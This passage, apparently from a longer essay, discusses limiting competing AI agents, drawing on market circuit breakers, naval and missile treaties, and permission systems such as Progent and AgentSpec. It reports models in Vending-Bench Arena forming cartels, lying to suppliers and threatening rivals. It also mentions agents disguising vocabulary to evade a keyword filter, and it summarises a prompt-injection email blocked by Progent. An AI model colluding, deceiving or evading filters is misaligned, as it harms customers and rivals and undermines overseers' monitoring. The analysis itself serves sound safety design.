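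A kill switch cancels a firm's outstanding orders and stops it from sending more, without anyone having to find the cause of the problem first. Since 2018, European rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have one.

Price bands limit the prices at which an order can trade once it reaches the exchange. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, American share prices fell sharply and recovered within minutes, and a few shares briefly traded for a cent. Exchanges now refuse to trade most large companies' shares at prices more than 5% above or below the average of the previous five minutes, with wider bands for low-priced shares and near the close. If the best available price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

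Circuit breakers pause the whole market. In the United States, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 share index stops trading for 15 minutes, a 13% fall stops it for another 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day.

Unlike these hard limits, a *batch auction* removes the reward for a harmful kind of competition. On most exchanges, the first order to arrive gets the trade, so firms spend heavily on being a few millionths of a second faster than their rivals. *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Budish, Cramton and Shim, 2015) proposed collecting orders for a short interval, such as a tenth of a second, and then trading them all at a single price. A trader who learns something 10 microseconds before everyone else can then use that lead only if the news arrives in the last 10 microseconds of the interval, or one ten-thousandth of its length. If the news arrives earlier in the interval, traders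 have to compete on price.

The race between traders to act first is expensive. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022) examined messages to the London Stock Exchange, including failed attempts to trade, and found about one race a minute in each of the largest companies' shares, with races accounting for roughly a fifth of trading. Handling requests in batches would also suit the job queue in one of Anthropic's experiments, which agents flooded by asking for a place 30 times a second. If the queue admitted jobs once a minute by lot and counted only one request per agent, agents would gain nothing by asking more often.

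### Whether pauses calm trading

An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange helped end the flash crash by pausing trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds. The pause gave traders time to check whether anything had happened to justify the fall. Buyers then returned, and the price began to recover. The exchanges also cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices far from normal, so firms that had profited from those trades lost their gains.

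China had the opposite experience in January 2016. Its new circuit breaker paused trading for 15 minutes when a major share index fell 5%, and closed the market for the day when it fell 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day of the year, the market reopened after the pause and hit the 7% limit within minutes. On 7 January it closed less than half an hour after opening. The authorities suspended the rule that evening.

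Economists call this the *magnet effect*. People who may need to sell that day have a reason to do so before the circuit breaker closes the market, and their sales push the price towards the threshold. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024), Chen and colleagues built a mathematical model of this behaviour, in which a circuit breaker makes prices more volatile near the threshold and more likely to reach it. The Chinese episode fits the model but does not prove it. China's currency was falling that week, and a ban on share sales by large investors was about to expire, so many people had other reasons to sell.

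The American circuit breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, and the market did not reach the 13% threshold on any of those days. A working group led by the exchanges found no significant magnet effect. The exchanges were assessing their own rule, and the index ended one of those days down 12%, but the difference from China is plausible. China's thresholds for pausing and closing the market were only two percentage points apart, while the American thresholds for the first and second pauses were six points apart, and the threshold for closure was higher still.

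The same risk arises if an operator freezes a shared server when agents start to fight. If the freeze preserves what each agent has gained, an agent that expects a freeze will try to lock out its rivals first. Restoring the server to its state before the fight would remove that incentive, much as cancelling the trades did in 2010.

### Pricing agents that stop competing

The pricing game in which Anthropic's agents agreed on minimum prices was a *Bertrand game*, in which sellers of identical goods set prices and buyers go to the cheapest. Between three and eight agents played, and each paid the same wholesale price of 10 and aimed to maximize its own profit. In the first round, one agent pointed out that a price war "just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round the agents had reached their explicit agreement over a private channel.

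Undercutting rivals can raise a seller's profit in one round but lower it over many. Suppose three sellers with a unit cost of 10 charge 15 and split 90 buyers equally. Each earns a profit of 150 per round. A seller that drops its price to 14.99 gets all 90 buyers and earns about 449 that round. But if the others respond with a price war that wipes out everyone's profit, it gives up 150 in every later round. Staying at 15 is more profitable if the seller expects sales at that price to continue for more than about three rounds. With eight sellers, the threshold is about eight rounds because each gets a smaller share of the joint profit.

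Anthropic then removed the private channel and every other way for the agents to talk directly, but they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Anthropic calls this collusion too, although identical prices alone do not establish it. Whether it is collusion depends on how far the price stays above 10, since sellers that compete hard also end up charging the same price, close to cost.

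Earlier research makes Anthropic's interpretation plausible. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano and colleagues, 2020) describes an experiment in which simple learning programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs settled on prices above the competitive level and punished undercutting, although they had not been told to do so and could not communicate. Assad and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern at German petrol stations. Where two or three stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them appeared to have adopted pricing algorithms.

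An explicit agreement on a price floor is a clear case of a cartel, but competition law generally allows a firm to watch its rivals' public prices and match them. Banning private messages would therefore remove the clearest offence, but customers could still pay almost as much.

### Lies, cartels and threats in Vending-Bench Arena

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model runs a simulated vending machine for a year and is scored on the money it has at the end. The model starts with $500 and deals with suppliers and customers by email. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can write to each other. Each model is instructed to do whatever it takes to maximize its balance.

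Claude models have repeatedly formed cartels in this setting. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Opus 4.6 had organised one that raised the price of water to $3, and had steered rivals towards expensive suppliers. The newsletter Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that a later model, Mythos, sold stock to a competitor until the competitor depended on it, and could then dictate the competitor's prices. In the same round of tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 behaved almost faultlessly and won its Arena contest by charging less. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start a cartel in the Arena, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of other business simulations.

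Agreements on prices often broke down. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026) describes a game between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3. Each bought drinks for $1.50 apiece and resold them, and Sol persuaded the others to charge at least $2.15. Sol then cut its own price to $2.14, and Opus's sales of water fell to zero overnight. Opus accused Sol of manipulation but declined to report it, saying that undercutting was competition, not fraud. When Opus matched the price, Sol asked the simulated management to fine or disqualify Opus for breaking their agreement. Management acknowledged every complaint but never acted.

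Opus had a point, because competition law normally encourages firms to undercut a cartel. But Sol had apparently used a false promise to get its rivals to raise their prices first. Customers gained little from the broken promise, because Opus matched Sol's price and both then charged $2.14, one cent below the cartel price and 64 cents above cost. Across the contest, Opus 5 broke eleven agreements, Sol two and Kimi K3 one, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

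Threats helped hold some cartels together. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes how Opus 4.8 warned a rival that Opus and another seller had deeper reserves and would outlast the rival in a price war. In one run, Opus wondered whether a rival might report it for collusion, concluded that the rules did not clearly forbid collusion, and raised its prices for core drinks by about 34%. In another, it turned down a cartel because the rules probably banned it. Andon Labs thinks the model was avoiding punishment, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had refused on ethical grounds. An agent motivated by avoiding punishment will probably keep to a limit only where it expects someone to enforce it.

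Anthropic traces some of the misconduct to training. According to its system card for Opus 4.8, training Opus 4.7 in business skills and in withstanding hostile agents unintentionally contributed to dishonesty. Anthropic removed this training for Opus 4.8, and the dishonesty that Andon Labs had seen in Vending-Bench disappeared.

The change made Opus 4.8 easier to exploit. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent suppliers as Opus 4.7 had, including more than $9,000 in one run for a worthless "membership", and it paid suppliers about twice as much. In *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that the same change also made the model easier to hijack with instructions hidden in web pages and files. Cheating and resisting cheats seem to require related skills, so a developer that trains an agent for competition has to teach it to recognise tricks without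 teaching it to use them.

Removing the training did not end collusion. Anderson states in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that the lies, cartels and threats disappeared in Opus 4.8, but Andon Labs found that the model still fixed prices, though less often than earlier models.

Later models show that an agent can learn one limit and not another. According to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Opus 5 had proposed or joined cartels in all six of its Arena games, while Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. But Opus 5.5 still lied to suppliers. In one run it told a new supplier that its last distributor's prices were about 21% lower than they really were. GPT-6 Sol, the first GPT model Andon Labs had caught lying to suppliers, won three of the four Arena games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7.

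Andon Labs calls a false statement a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see when it wrote the statement, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the figure up. This is a workable test of intention that courts can rarely apply to people. It requires access to the model's working record, which a victim of the lie would not normally have.

It is uncertain how well any of this predicts conduct in real markets. The instructions rewarded only money, nobody punished misconduct, and the models often recognised that they were in a simulation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 remembered reading the paper about the benchmark, treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions, placed only small orders, and ranked 12th. Suspecting a simulation may lead an agent to behave well because it thinks it is being tested,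 or to cheat because it thinks nobody is real, so its conduct with real customers could be worse or better.

### Rules for trading agents and pricing software

Regulators have mostly applied existing safeguards to new kinds of trader. In 2025, India's securities regulator introduced rules for automated trading by retail investors, which took full effect in April 2026. Exchanges attach an identifier to each algorithm's orders and can shut down a single algorithm without affecting its owner's other trades. If customers cannot see how an algorithm decides, its provider must register with the regulator and keep a research report on it. This requirement seems to cover agents built on language models. In the United States, FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, warned in December 2025 that AI agents might exceed the authority their users meant to give them, and suggested that firms restrict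 what agents can do and track their actions.

Rules on pricing software have focused on information that rivals share. RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords, and the US Justice Department accused it of using confidential data from competing landlords to do so. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, the software may not use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, and RealPage may train its models on such data only if it is at least 12 months old. These terms limit the means a machine may use but do not cap the rent it may recommend, and an inspector can check compliance by examining the data that goes into the software.

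Since December 2025, New York has banned landlords from setting rents with software that combines data from several landlords and recommends what to charge. California's law, in force since January 2026, covers every industry. It forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or pressuring anyone to adopt the price it recommends. But firms that only use the same product may be acting lawfully. In August 2025, a federal appeals court rejected a claim against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip that had each licensed the same pricing software, because the licences themselves did not restrain competition between the hotels.

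None of these rules clearly covers agents that belong to unconnected sellers and match each other's public prices, as Anthropic's did. A marketplace could make such matching less stable by limiting how often sellers can change prices. If eight sellers can respond to a price cut within a minute, a high price holds as long as each expects it to last more than about eight minutes. If they can change prices only once a month, an undercutter keeps all the customers for a month, and each seller must expect the high price to last about eight months. But honest sellers would also have to wait up to a month to pass on a fall in their costs.

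## Whether banned means are replaced by other harmful ones

When Anthropic removed the private channel its pricing agents had used to fix prices, the agents matched each other's public prices instead. This is *substitution*, a shift from banned means to permitted ones that do comparable harm. The third premise holds only if substitution does not cancel the benefits of a ban.

### When a ban lowers total harm

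An agent that loses its preferred means will turn to whichever remaining one benefits it most, regardless of the harm to others. The ban lowers total harm if this replacement is less harmful. Because total harm is the harm of each use multiplied by the number of uses, the ban can also work if the replacement is more harmful but so much less effective that agents seldom use it.

Suppose a shared server has 100 disputes a month, and the agent that starts each one can obstruct its rival in three ways.

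| Means | Agent's gain (hours of machine time) | Rival's loss (hours of work) |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the rival's files | 6 | 30 |
| Lock the rival's account | 8 | 10 |
| Slow the rival's processes | 4 | 3 |

Locking the rival's account benefits the agent most, but it fails in 20 of the disputes because the rival has a second account. In those 20, the agent deletes files instead.

| Banned means | What agents do | Rivals' total loss (hours) |
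|---|---|---|
| None | 80 lockouts, 20 deletions | 1,400 |
| Deleting files | 80 lockouts, 20 slowdowns | 860 |
| Locking accounts | 100 deletions | 3,000 |
| Both | 100 slowdowns | 300 |

Banning deletion, the most harmful means, lowers total harm. Banning only lockouts, the second most harmful, more than doubles it, although a lockout ban also helps once deletion is impossible. An operator who can't impose both bans at once should therefore start with deletion. Agents can then switch only to milder means, and they would have to slow a rival on ten occasions to do as much harm as one deletion.

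The ban on lockouts could still work by itself if deletion took more effort. Deletion might then be more rewarding than slowing the rival in only 30 disputes, including the 20 where lockouts fail. In that case, the ban would lead to 30 deletions and 70 slowdowns, and the total would fall from 1,400 hours to 1,110.

### Effort moves to what nobody measures

Employers have a similar problem when they can measure only part of an employee's work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss paying teachers according to their students' test scores. The tests measure basic skills, so teachers have a reason to neglect curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure. A factory that pays workers for each item they make may get more items of worse quality.

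In their model, an employee divides attention among several tasks and dislikes extra work equally on all of them, so they spend each hour on the task that pays best. If one of two tasks pays a bonus and the employer can't measure the other, even a small bonus draws all the employee's attention to the first. If the employer needs the unmeasured task done, a fixed wage works better than a bonus. This assumes that people will willingly do some work without extra pay.

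Penalties can shift effort in the same way. If an operator fines agents for every lockout it detects, obstruction it can't detect becomes more attractive. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider excluding a whole activity instead, which they assume is easier than limiting its extent. An office can enforce a ban on personal phone calls more easily than a rule limiting them to 2% of working hours.

Whether excluding an activity is worthwhile depends on how well the employer can reward the main job. Suppose an hour of the main job produces $10, while *t* hours of private business earn the employee 12*t* − *t*² dollars. If the main job pays a commission of $9 an hour, the employee stops the private business after an hour and a half, because the main job then pays more. The private business has earned $15.75 and displaced work worth $15, so the employer should allow it. If the main job is hard to measure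 and the commission is therefore only $2 an hour, the employee continues for five hours, earning $35 and displacing work worth $50. A ban is then better, even though the first hour of private business earns $11, which is more than an hour of the main job produces.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that the rigid rules of bureaucracies are a reasonable response to work that is hard to measure. The same reasoning supports withholding administrator rights from agents rather than fining them for each misuse, because an operator can rarely measure how considerately an agent treats its rivals. But Holmstrom and Milgrom assume in their model that tasks are easy to exclude. Agents may need the same rights for honest work, and the two recognise that employers can't always separate tasks either. For example, a worker who makes things can always save time by taking less care.

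### From battleships to cruisers

In February 1922, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty to end their race to build battleships. The treaty, reprinted in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), capped the replacement tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Aircraft carriers had their own caps. Other warships could displace up to 10,000 tons and carry guns of up to eight inches, and the treaty did not limit their number.

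The negotiators knew about this gap. *Peace and Disarmament* (Fanning, 1994) recounts that France insisted on 90,000 tons of submarines, and that the British then refused to limit the cruisers and destroyers they would need to counter those submarines.

At the time of the First World War, cruisers normally displaced between 6,000 and 7,500 tons. Navies then began building up to the 10,000-ton limit. By November 1928, the British Empire had completed seven such ships and was building six more, according to Hansard (1928), the record of the British parliament. The United States was building eight, and its Senate was considering a bill for another 15. By February 1937, the six main navies had built or begun 62 cruisers with eight-inch guns (Hansard, 1937).

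The treaty was only part of the reason for the competition in cruisers. American officers had admired a 9,750-ton British cruiser during the war, and in 1920 one of their admirals proposed building ten 10,000-ton ships. The competition was also more about size and guns than numbers, since the number of British cruisers of all types fell from 112 in 1914 to 51 in 1928.

Even with this substitution, the treaty probably reduced naval building. American naval planners had wanted 820,000 tons of capital ships, 295,000 more than the treaty allowed. The 18 heavy cruisers that the United States had built or begun by 1937 totaled only about 180,000 tons. This comparison somewhat overstates the treaty's effect, because Congress might never have paid for all those battleships. But the race in capital ships stopped for more than a decade, until Japan left the treaty system and the limits expired at the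 end of 1936.

The signatories also acted on the gap by signing a second treaty in London in 1930, which capped heavy cruisers. According to a newspaper report from that year in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, the United States cut its planned total from 23 to 18, and Japan agreed to stay at 12.

The treaty also let countries convert two capital ships into aircraft carriers instead of scrapping them, which encouraged conversions, according to a history published by the U.S. Navy. Japan built the *Akagi* and the *Kaga* on the hulls of a battlecruiser and a battleship, and both carriers took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The treaty's negotiators had limited carriers too, but they considered the battleship the decisive weapon, and carriers proved more dangerous than they expected. People who rank the means available to AI agents by harm could similarly underestimate a substitute.

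### From launchers to warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I, in May 1972. According to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*, the United States could keep 1,054 silos for intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union 1,618. The agreements also capped launch tubes on submarines but did not limit bombers or the number of warheads per missile.

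Both countries then added warheads to their missiles using MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles), which let one missile send several warheads to different targets. By the mid-1970s, American intercontinental missiles carried about 2,200 warheads, according to Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008). The Soviet Union deployed its first MIRVed missile in 1974 and within about five years had almost 500, carrying more than 3,000 warheads in total. MIRVs eventually helped take the superpowers' arsenals past 10,000 warheads (Arms Control Wonk, *Retrospectives on MIRVing in the First Nuclear Age*, 2016).

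The extra warheads also made a first strike look more rewarding. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles, and an attacker needs two warheads to destroy one enemy silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires all its missiles destroys only 500 silos. With ten warheads per missile, it can destroy all 1,000 silos with 200 missiles and keep 800. Podvig found that American intelligence had overestimated the accuracy of Soviet missiles, so the danger was smaller than it seemed. But fear of a Soviet first strike helped start a large American build-up.

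Gerard Smith, director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, who argued for banning MIRVs, warned American officials of this shift in 1969. His remark gave Kieninger (2016) its title, *Diverting the Arms Race into the Permitted Channels*. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, later said he wished he had thought harder about the consequences of MIRVs. Michael Krepon, writing for Arms Control Wonk, finds this less than candid, arguing that everyone involved understood the consequences and that hard-liners on both sides wanted the gap left open. The United States had started testing MIRVs in 1968, before the talks began, so SALT I did not cause the shift, though it failed to stop it.

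SALT I still stopped the growth in the number of missile launchers. FAS's *SALT 1* says the Soviet Union had been deploying about 200 intercontinental missiles a year. By Podvig's count, which omits some older types, the Soviet total stayed close to 1,400 from 1976 to 1990. Without the limit, the Soviet Union could have put multiple warheads on many more missiles. The companion treaty on missile defences lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The limit on launchers was meant to be temporary. Aerospace Corporation (2021) describes it as a holding action to give the two sides time to negotiate further, but they did not agree to reduce their strategic warheads until the START treaty of 1991.

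### Agents that search for gaps

Navies adapted slowly to the Washington treaty. More than six years after it, the United States had not yet completed a 10,000-ton cruiser. An AI agent can adapt much faster, because it can try a second command moments after the first one fails.

A capable agent may also search the permitted set more thoroughly than the person who wrote the rules. Suppose an agent could obstruct its rivals in 100 ways, and the rules ban 95 of them. An agent that considers five of the 100 at random has about a 23% chance of finding one the rules allow, while an agent that considers 50 has about a 97% chance. A list of bans that works against today's agents may therefore fail against the next generation, even if nothing else has changed. New software will also add means that the list's author never considered.

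The rule's author can also use a capable agent to look for gaps. This helps, but an agent trying to obstruct a rival needs to find only one serious gap that the author missed.

An agent trained to respect the purpose of a rule may leave an obvious loophole unused, as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 apparently did when it won its vending contest by charging less. But some of the Mythos 5 agents working on mathematics disguised their vocabulary to get around a keyword filter they had imagined.

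Operators can leave less room for substitution by writing broader limits, such as the rule against changing whether or how fast another principal's process runs. A limit on effects can go further. For example, a rule that no agent may cause another user to lose more than three hours of work applies whichever command the agent uses. START moved in this direction by counting warheads as well as launchers. A short list of permitted actions is stricter still, because it also excludes actions its author did not think of.

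These limits make the third premise more plausible than a list of individual bans does, but agents could still switch to other harmful means. An operator can enforce a limit on effects only if it can measure them, so agents may shift to harm that is harder to measure, such as corrupting a rival's data so subtly that nobody notices for weeks. Agents may also cause harm by combining permitted actions. For example, an agent allowed to read files and send messages can leak a secret.

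Broad limits also rule out useful work. In the server example, banning deletions and lockouts leaves 300 hours of harm a month from slowdowns. The operator could prevent the slowdowns too by withholding administrator rights from every agent. But if the agents use those rights for honest work worth 500 hours a month, the server's users would be better off with the slowdowns.

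## Writing down which actions agents may take

An operator can enforce a limit only after someone writes it in a form that a machine can check. "Do not sabotage your colleagues" is clear enough for most people, but a program that receives a command to delete a file needs a rule that returns yes or no. The second premise, that people can describe the most harmful means in advance, therefore depends on how well such rules separate sabotage from ordinary work.

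### Permitted sets

An agent's *state*, *s*, is the situation it is in, including everything a rule may refer to, such as which processes are running and who owns them. If *A* is the agent's action space, the limits are a function *P* that maps each state *s* to *P*(*s*), the set of actions in *A* that the agent may take in that state.

The same command can be permitted in one state of the system and banned in another. An agent may stop process 412 while that process belongs to the agent's principal. If the process ends and the operating system reuses the number 412 for another user's process, the agent may not stop the new process.

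When several agents act at once, the outcome depends on their *joint action*, meaning one action from each. Suppose a database has two copies, and each of two agents can either restart its own copy or wait. The database goes down if both agents restart their copies together, but the other three joint actions are harmless. Separate rules for each agent can't forbid the harmful joint action and still allow all three harmless ones. The operator can forbid one agent to restart its copy, which also rules out a harmless joint action, or add whose turn it is to the state so that the agents take turns.

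### Laws for robot traffic

*On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) studies restrictions that a designer sets before the agents start work. Its example is a building full of mobile robots, each programmed by a different person. A central controller would have to deal with every near-collision, and robots that negotiated would have to stop at every encounter. A rule that all robots keep to the right prevents head-on collisions without a central controller or negotiation.

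Shoham and Tennenholtz define a *social law* as a set of constraints, each of which forbids an action under a given condition. A law against all movement would prevent robots from colliding, but also from getting anything done. Shoham and Tennenholtz therefore single out *focal states*, the situations an agent may legitimately want to reach. They call a law *useful* if an agent in any focal state can reach any other focal state by permitted actions, whatever lawful actions the other agents take.

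Two of their traffic laws show how much the choice of law matters. The first makes all robots follow a single winding loop through every square of a grid without stopping. No robots collide, but on a grid of 100 by 100 squares a robot needs 9,999 steps to reach the square just behind it. The second law, which requires robots that can detect their neighbours, lays one-way streets over the grid and gives priority at junctions to whichever robot arrives first. On a large grid with relatively few robots, a journey as long as one side of the grid takes at most about three times as long as it would if the robot were alone.

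Finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, like finding a workable sequence of promises in a disarmament game. In the cases that Shoham and Tennenholtz use for their proof, actions come in pairs, and each action works only if the law bans its opposite. At most one action in each pair can therefore work, but an agent needs at least one working action at every stage of its route. With 30 pairs, there are more than a billion ways to choose which actions work, and a choice that lets an agent through one stage may block it at another. The problem is much easier when the state splits into a few components, such as a robot's position and the angle of its arm, and only a few laws affect each one. A designer also has to solve it only once, before the agents start.

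A useful law may still forbid more than it needs to. In *Minimal Social Laws*, Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (1998) therefore look for useful laws with as few constraints as possible, so that agents have more room to adapt when their abilities or goals change.

Whether a useful law exists for the three agents that have to rewrite one backend depends on which goals count as legitimate. If each agent must end up with the live backend in its own language, no law is useful, because only one of them can succeed. If each agent only has to produce a complete, working version in its own directory, a useful law is easy to find. The operator has to choose between these goals before writing any rules, and that choice partly settles the dispute.

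The theory also assumes that every agent obeys. Tennenholtz (1998) points out that when agents have different designers, some agents may find it irrational to follow a given law.

### Removing actions by estimated risk

A social law has to be safe whatever the agents choose to do within it. Pernpeintner (2021), in *Toward a Self-Learning Governance Loop for Competitive Multi-Attribute MAS*, uses the agents' past behaviour instead. A supervising program sets a new permitted set at every step. It does not try to work out what the agents want, because an agent may act in a certain way only to mislead its rivals. The procedure has five steps:

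1. Count how often each agent has taken each action in the present state, and turn the counts into probabilities. If the program has never seen an agent in that state, it treats all the agent's actions as equally likely.
2. Multiply the agents' probabilities to get the chance of each joint action. This assumes that the agents choose independently of each other within a step.
3. Add up the chances of all joint actions that lead to a forbidden state.
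4. If the total exceeds a chosen threshold, find the one action, by any agent, that is part of the largest share of this risk, and remove it. Doing nothing always remains permitted.
5. Repeat the fourth step until the total is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose agents A and B work on a database with a main copy and a backup, and the forbidden states are those in which neither copy works. The table gives the chance of each joint action.

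| | B waits (50%) | B restarts the backup (40%) | B erases both copies (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A waits (50%)** | 25% | 20% | 5% (forbidden) |
| **A restarts the main copy (30%)** | 15% | 12% (forbidden) | 3% (forbidden) |
| **A runs tests (20%)** | 10% | 8% | 2% (forbidden) |

The total risk is 22%. A's restart is involved in 15 percentage points of that risk, B's restart in 12, B's erasure in 10 and A's tests in 2. With a threshold of 5%, the program first removes A's restart, which lowers the total to 7%. All of the remaining risk comes from erasure, so the program removes erasure next and the total falls to zero. A may now wait or run tests, and B may wait or restart the backup.

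According to Pernpeintner, the procedure never removes more than necessary, and it always brings the total down to the threshold if the risk when everyone does nothing does not exceed that threshold. The proof is in *Self-Learning Restriction-Based Governance of Multi-Agent Systems* (Oesterle, 2024), the same researcher's doctoral thesis under a new surname.

But the total can understate the real risk, because the program does not rescale the probabilities after it removes an action. With a threshold of 8%, it would stop after removing A's restart, when the total is 7%. A then has to do something else in the 30% of cases where it would have restarted the main copy. B still erases both copies 10% of the time, so the real risk is 10%, which is above the threshold.

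The procedure can also remove the wrong agent's action. Suppose A runs tests 90% of the time and otherwise waits, while B has two ways to destroy the database and uses each 30% of the time. A's tests coincide with 54 percentage points of the risk, more than either of B's destructive actions, so the program bans the tests. With a threshold of 10%, it then stops because the remaining total is 6%, although B still destroys the database 60% of the time. With a threshold of 2%, it goes on to ban both destructive actions but never restores A's tests, so it removes more than necessary. Rescaling the probabilities after each removal, and ranking actions by how much their removal lowers the real risk, would avoid both mistakes in this example.

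A harder problem is that once the program has recorded an agent's action in a given state, it assigns a probability of zero in that state to any action the agent has never taken. The program will therefore not ban erasure until it has happened at least once.

Pernpeintner tested the method in a simulated smart home where agents could switch five things on or off. The forbidden states were those with the heating on and the window open. Without restrictions, this would happen about a quarter of the time. The program made it much rarer, and needed fewer restrictions as it learned. But the agents followed fixed, randomly generated habits, so none tried to get around the restrictions.

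The computation required rises steeply with the number of agents, because the program has to consider every joint action. With six actions each, two agents have 36 joint actions and ten agents have about 60 million. Pernpeintner also notes that this version needs a fixed group of agents. *Self-Learning Governance of Black-Box Multi-Agent Systems*, by Oesterle, Bartelt and colleagues, presents a later version that learns restrictions by trial and error instead of counting. One intended use is electronic trading platforms.

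### Commands, tools and effects

A rule can describe an action at several levels.

| Level | Example of a rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| System call | A program may not open files outside its own directory | Honest and hostile work use the same calls |
| Tool call | The agent may send email only to Alice | One flexible tool can do almost anything |
| Effect | No agent may cost another user more than three hours of work | Somebody has to predict or measure the effect |

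A rule can limit which system calls an agent may make, as DARPA did when it allowed seven in its hacking contest. Such a rule is hard to bypass because almost everything a program does to files, processes or the network passes through system calls. But it is hard to tell from system calls what an action is for. An editor saving a document may create a temporary file, write to it and delete the old version, and an agent destroying a rival's work may use the same calls.

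A tool call is a request by an agent to use one of the functions its developer has given it, such as sending an email. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies its rules to tool calls because an agent can affect the outside world only through its tools. A tool call also has a name and labelled inputs, such as the recipient of an email, which a program can check exactly. Such rules work less well when one of the tools runs any command the agent types. The rule-writer then has to interpret the command itself, and a command that deletes a file can be written in many ways.

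*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) lets rules depend on what such commands contain. Each rule specifies a triggering event, conditions to check and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, a rule can check whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, consult the user. Another rule checks a Python program before the agent runs it, and consults the user when the program both fetches material from an untrusted website and passes it on. Conditions can also refer to the agent's earlier actions.

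Wang and colleagues tested their rules on simulated household robots. Without the rules, the robots carried out up to 79% of hazardous instructions, depending on the category. The rules reduced this to zero, while the robots' success on safe tasks fell only from 59% to 54%. The researchers had written the rules from descriptions of the risks they then tested, so the result shows that rules can stop hazards somebody has already identified. In a separate test of coding agents, rules that a language model wrote from a few examples caught 87% of risky programs.

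One of the household rules shows how hard it is to write rules about effects rather than actions. It is meant to prevent water damage, but it stops the robot from pouring onto anything except a list of objects that may get wet, such as houseplants. The list is used in place of a prediction about damage, so the rule also blocks pouring into a safe container that nobody thought to include.

### Permitted lists and banned lists

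If agents are given a list of banned actions, they can use any new command added to a server, even for sabotage, until somebody adds that command to the list. A list of permitted actions prevents this, but it also blocks honest uses of the command until somebody permits it.

Progent uses a list of permitted tool calls, with optional bans that override permissions. It blocks any call that matches no rule. In one example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice, which include summarising recent emails and posting the summary to the user's Slack account. One of those emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. The agent's list has no entry for sending email, so Progent blocks the attempt, and the agent then posts the summary.

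A list of permitted actions that is short enough to be safe may leave out actions the agent needs. At the start, nobody knew that the task in Alice's email would require Slack. Progent therefore lets a language model write the first list and propose changes as the agent learns more. A separate program uses logic to compare the old and new lists. It accepts changes that only remove permissions, but somebody must approve any change that adds one. In one set of tests, only 6% of changes needed approval.

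On AgentDojo, a benchmark of such hidden instructions, Progent cut the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. The first list alone cut it to 2.5%, which suggests that a language model can often tell from the task which tools an agent will need. These attacks come from outsiders who want something unrelated to the user's task. A rival agent, however, may be able to do harm using only actions that its own task requires, and Shi and colleagues say that Progent cannot stop this. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that people who write Progent's rules by hand can make mistakes.

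### Force, trade and ownership

In *Comparative Ecology*, Miller and Drexler (1988) compare two settings in which many parties pursue their own ends. In a biological ecosystem, a creature may do anything that is physically possible, including eating its neighbours. Predators develop better teeth, and prey better armour. Trees use much of their energy to grow trunks that keep them out of each other's shade, though a low carpet of plants could catch the same light using less energy.

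In an idealised market, nobody can take another's property, so the only way to get something is to offer its owner a trade. Producers still compete, but by serving customers better. Human societies approximate this by catching and punishing thieves. Miller and Drexler argue that a computer system can make theft impossible, so that programs "could no more steal than human entities can travel faster than light". The system does this through *encapsulation*, which lets other programs reach an object only through the operations its owner offers.

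The shared-backend experiment resembled the biological ecosystem, since the agents' administrator rights let them do anything the machine could do. *Capability-based security* instead limits each program to the actions it has been given the right to take. A capability is an unforgeable token that gives a program the right to use one particular resource in particular ways. An agent with ordinary administrator rights can change any file whose name it knows, whereas an agent with a capability only for its own directory can change the files there but cannot even refer to a rival's.

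Miller and Drexler doubt that rules can also exclude fraud, even in a computer. The operating system records who owns a file, but not whether a seller's description is true. They expect buyers to protect themselves by being wary and relying on reputations.

Agents that belong to different organisations may have no common owner to decide who holds which rights. *JustAct* (2025) therefore requires every action to be justified by policy statements and an agreement that the parties have accepted. The action is permitted only if the statements are consistent with each other and their stated authors actually made them. An organisation can withhold permission by not making a statement that the action needs.

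### The same command, routine or hostile

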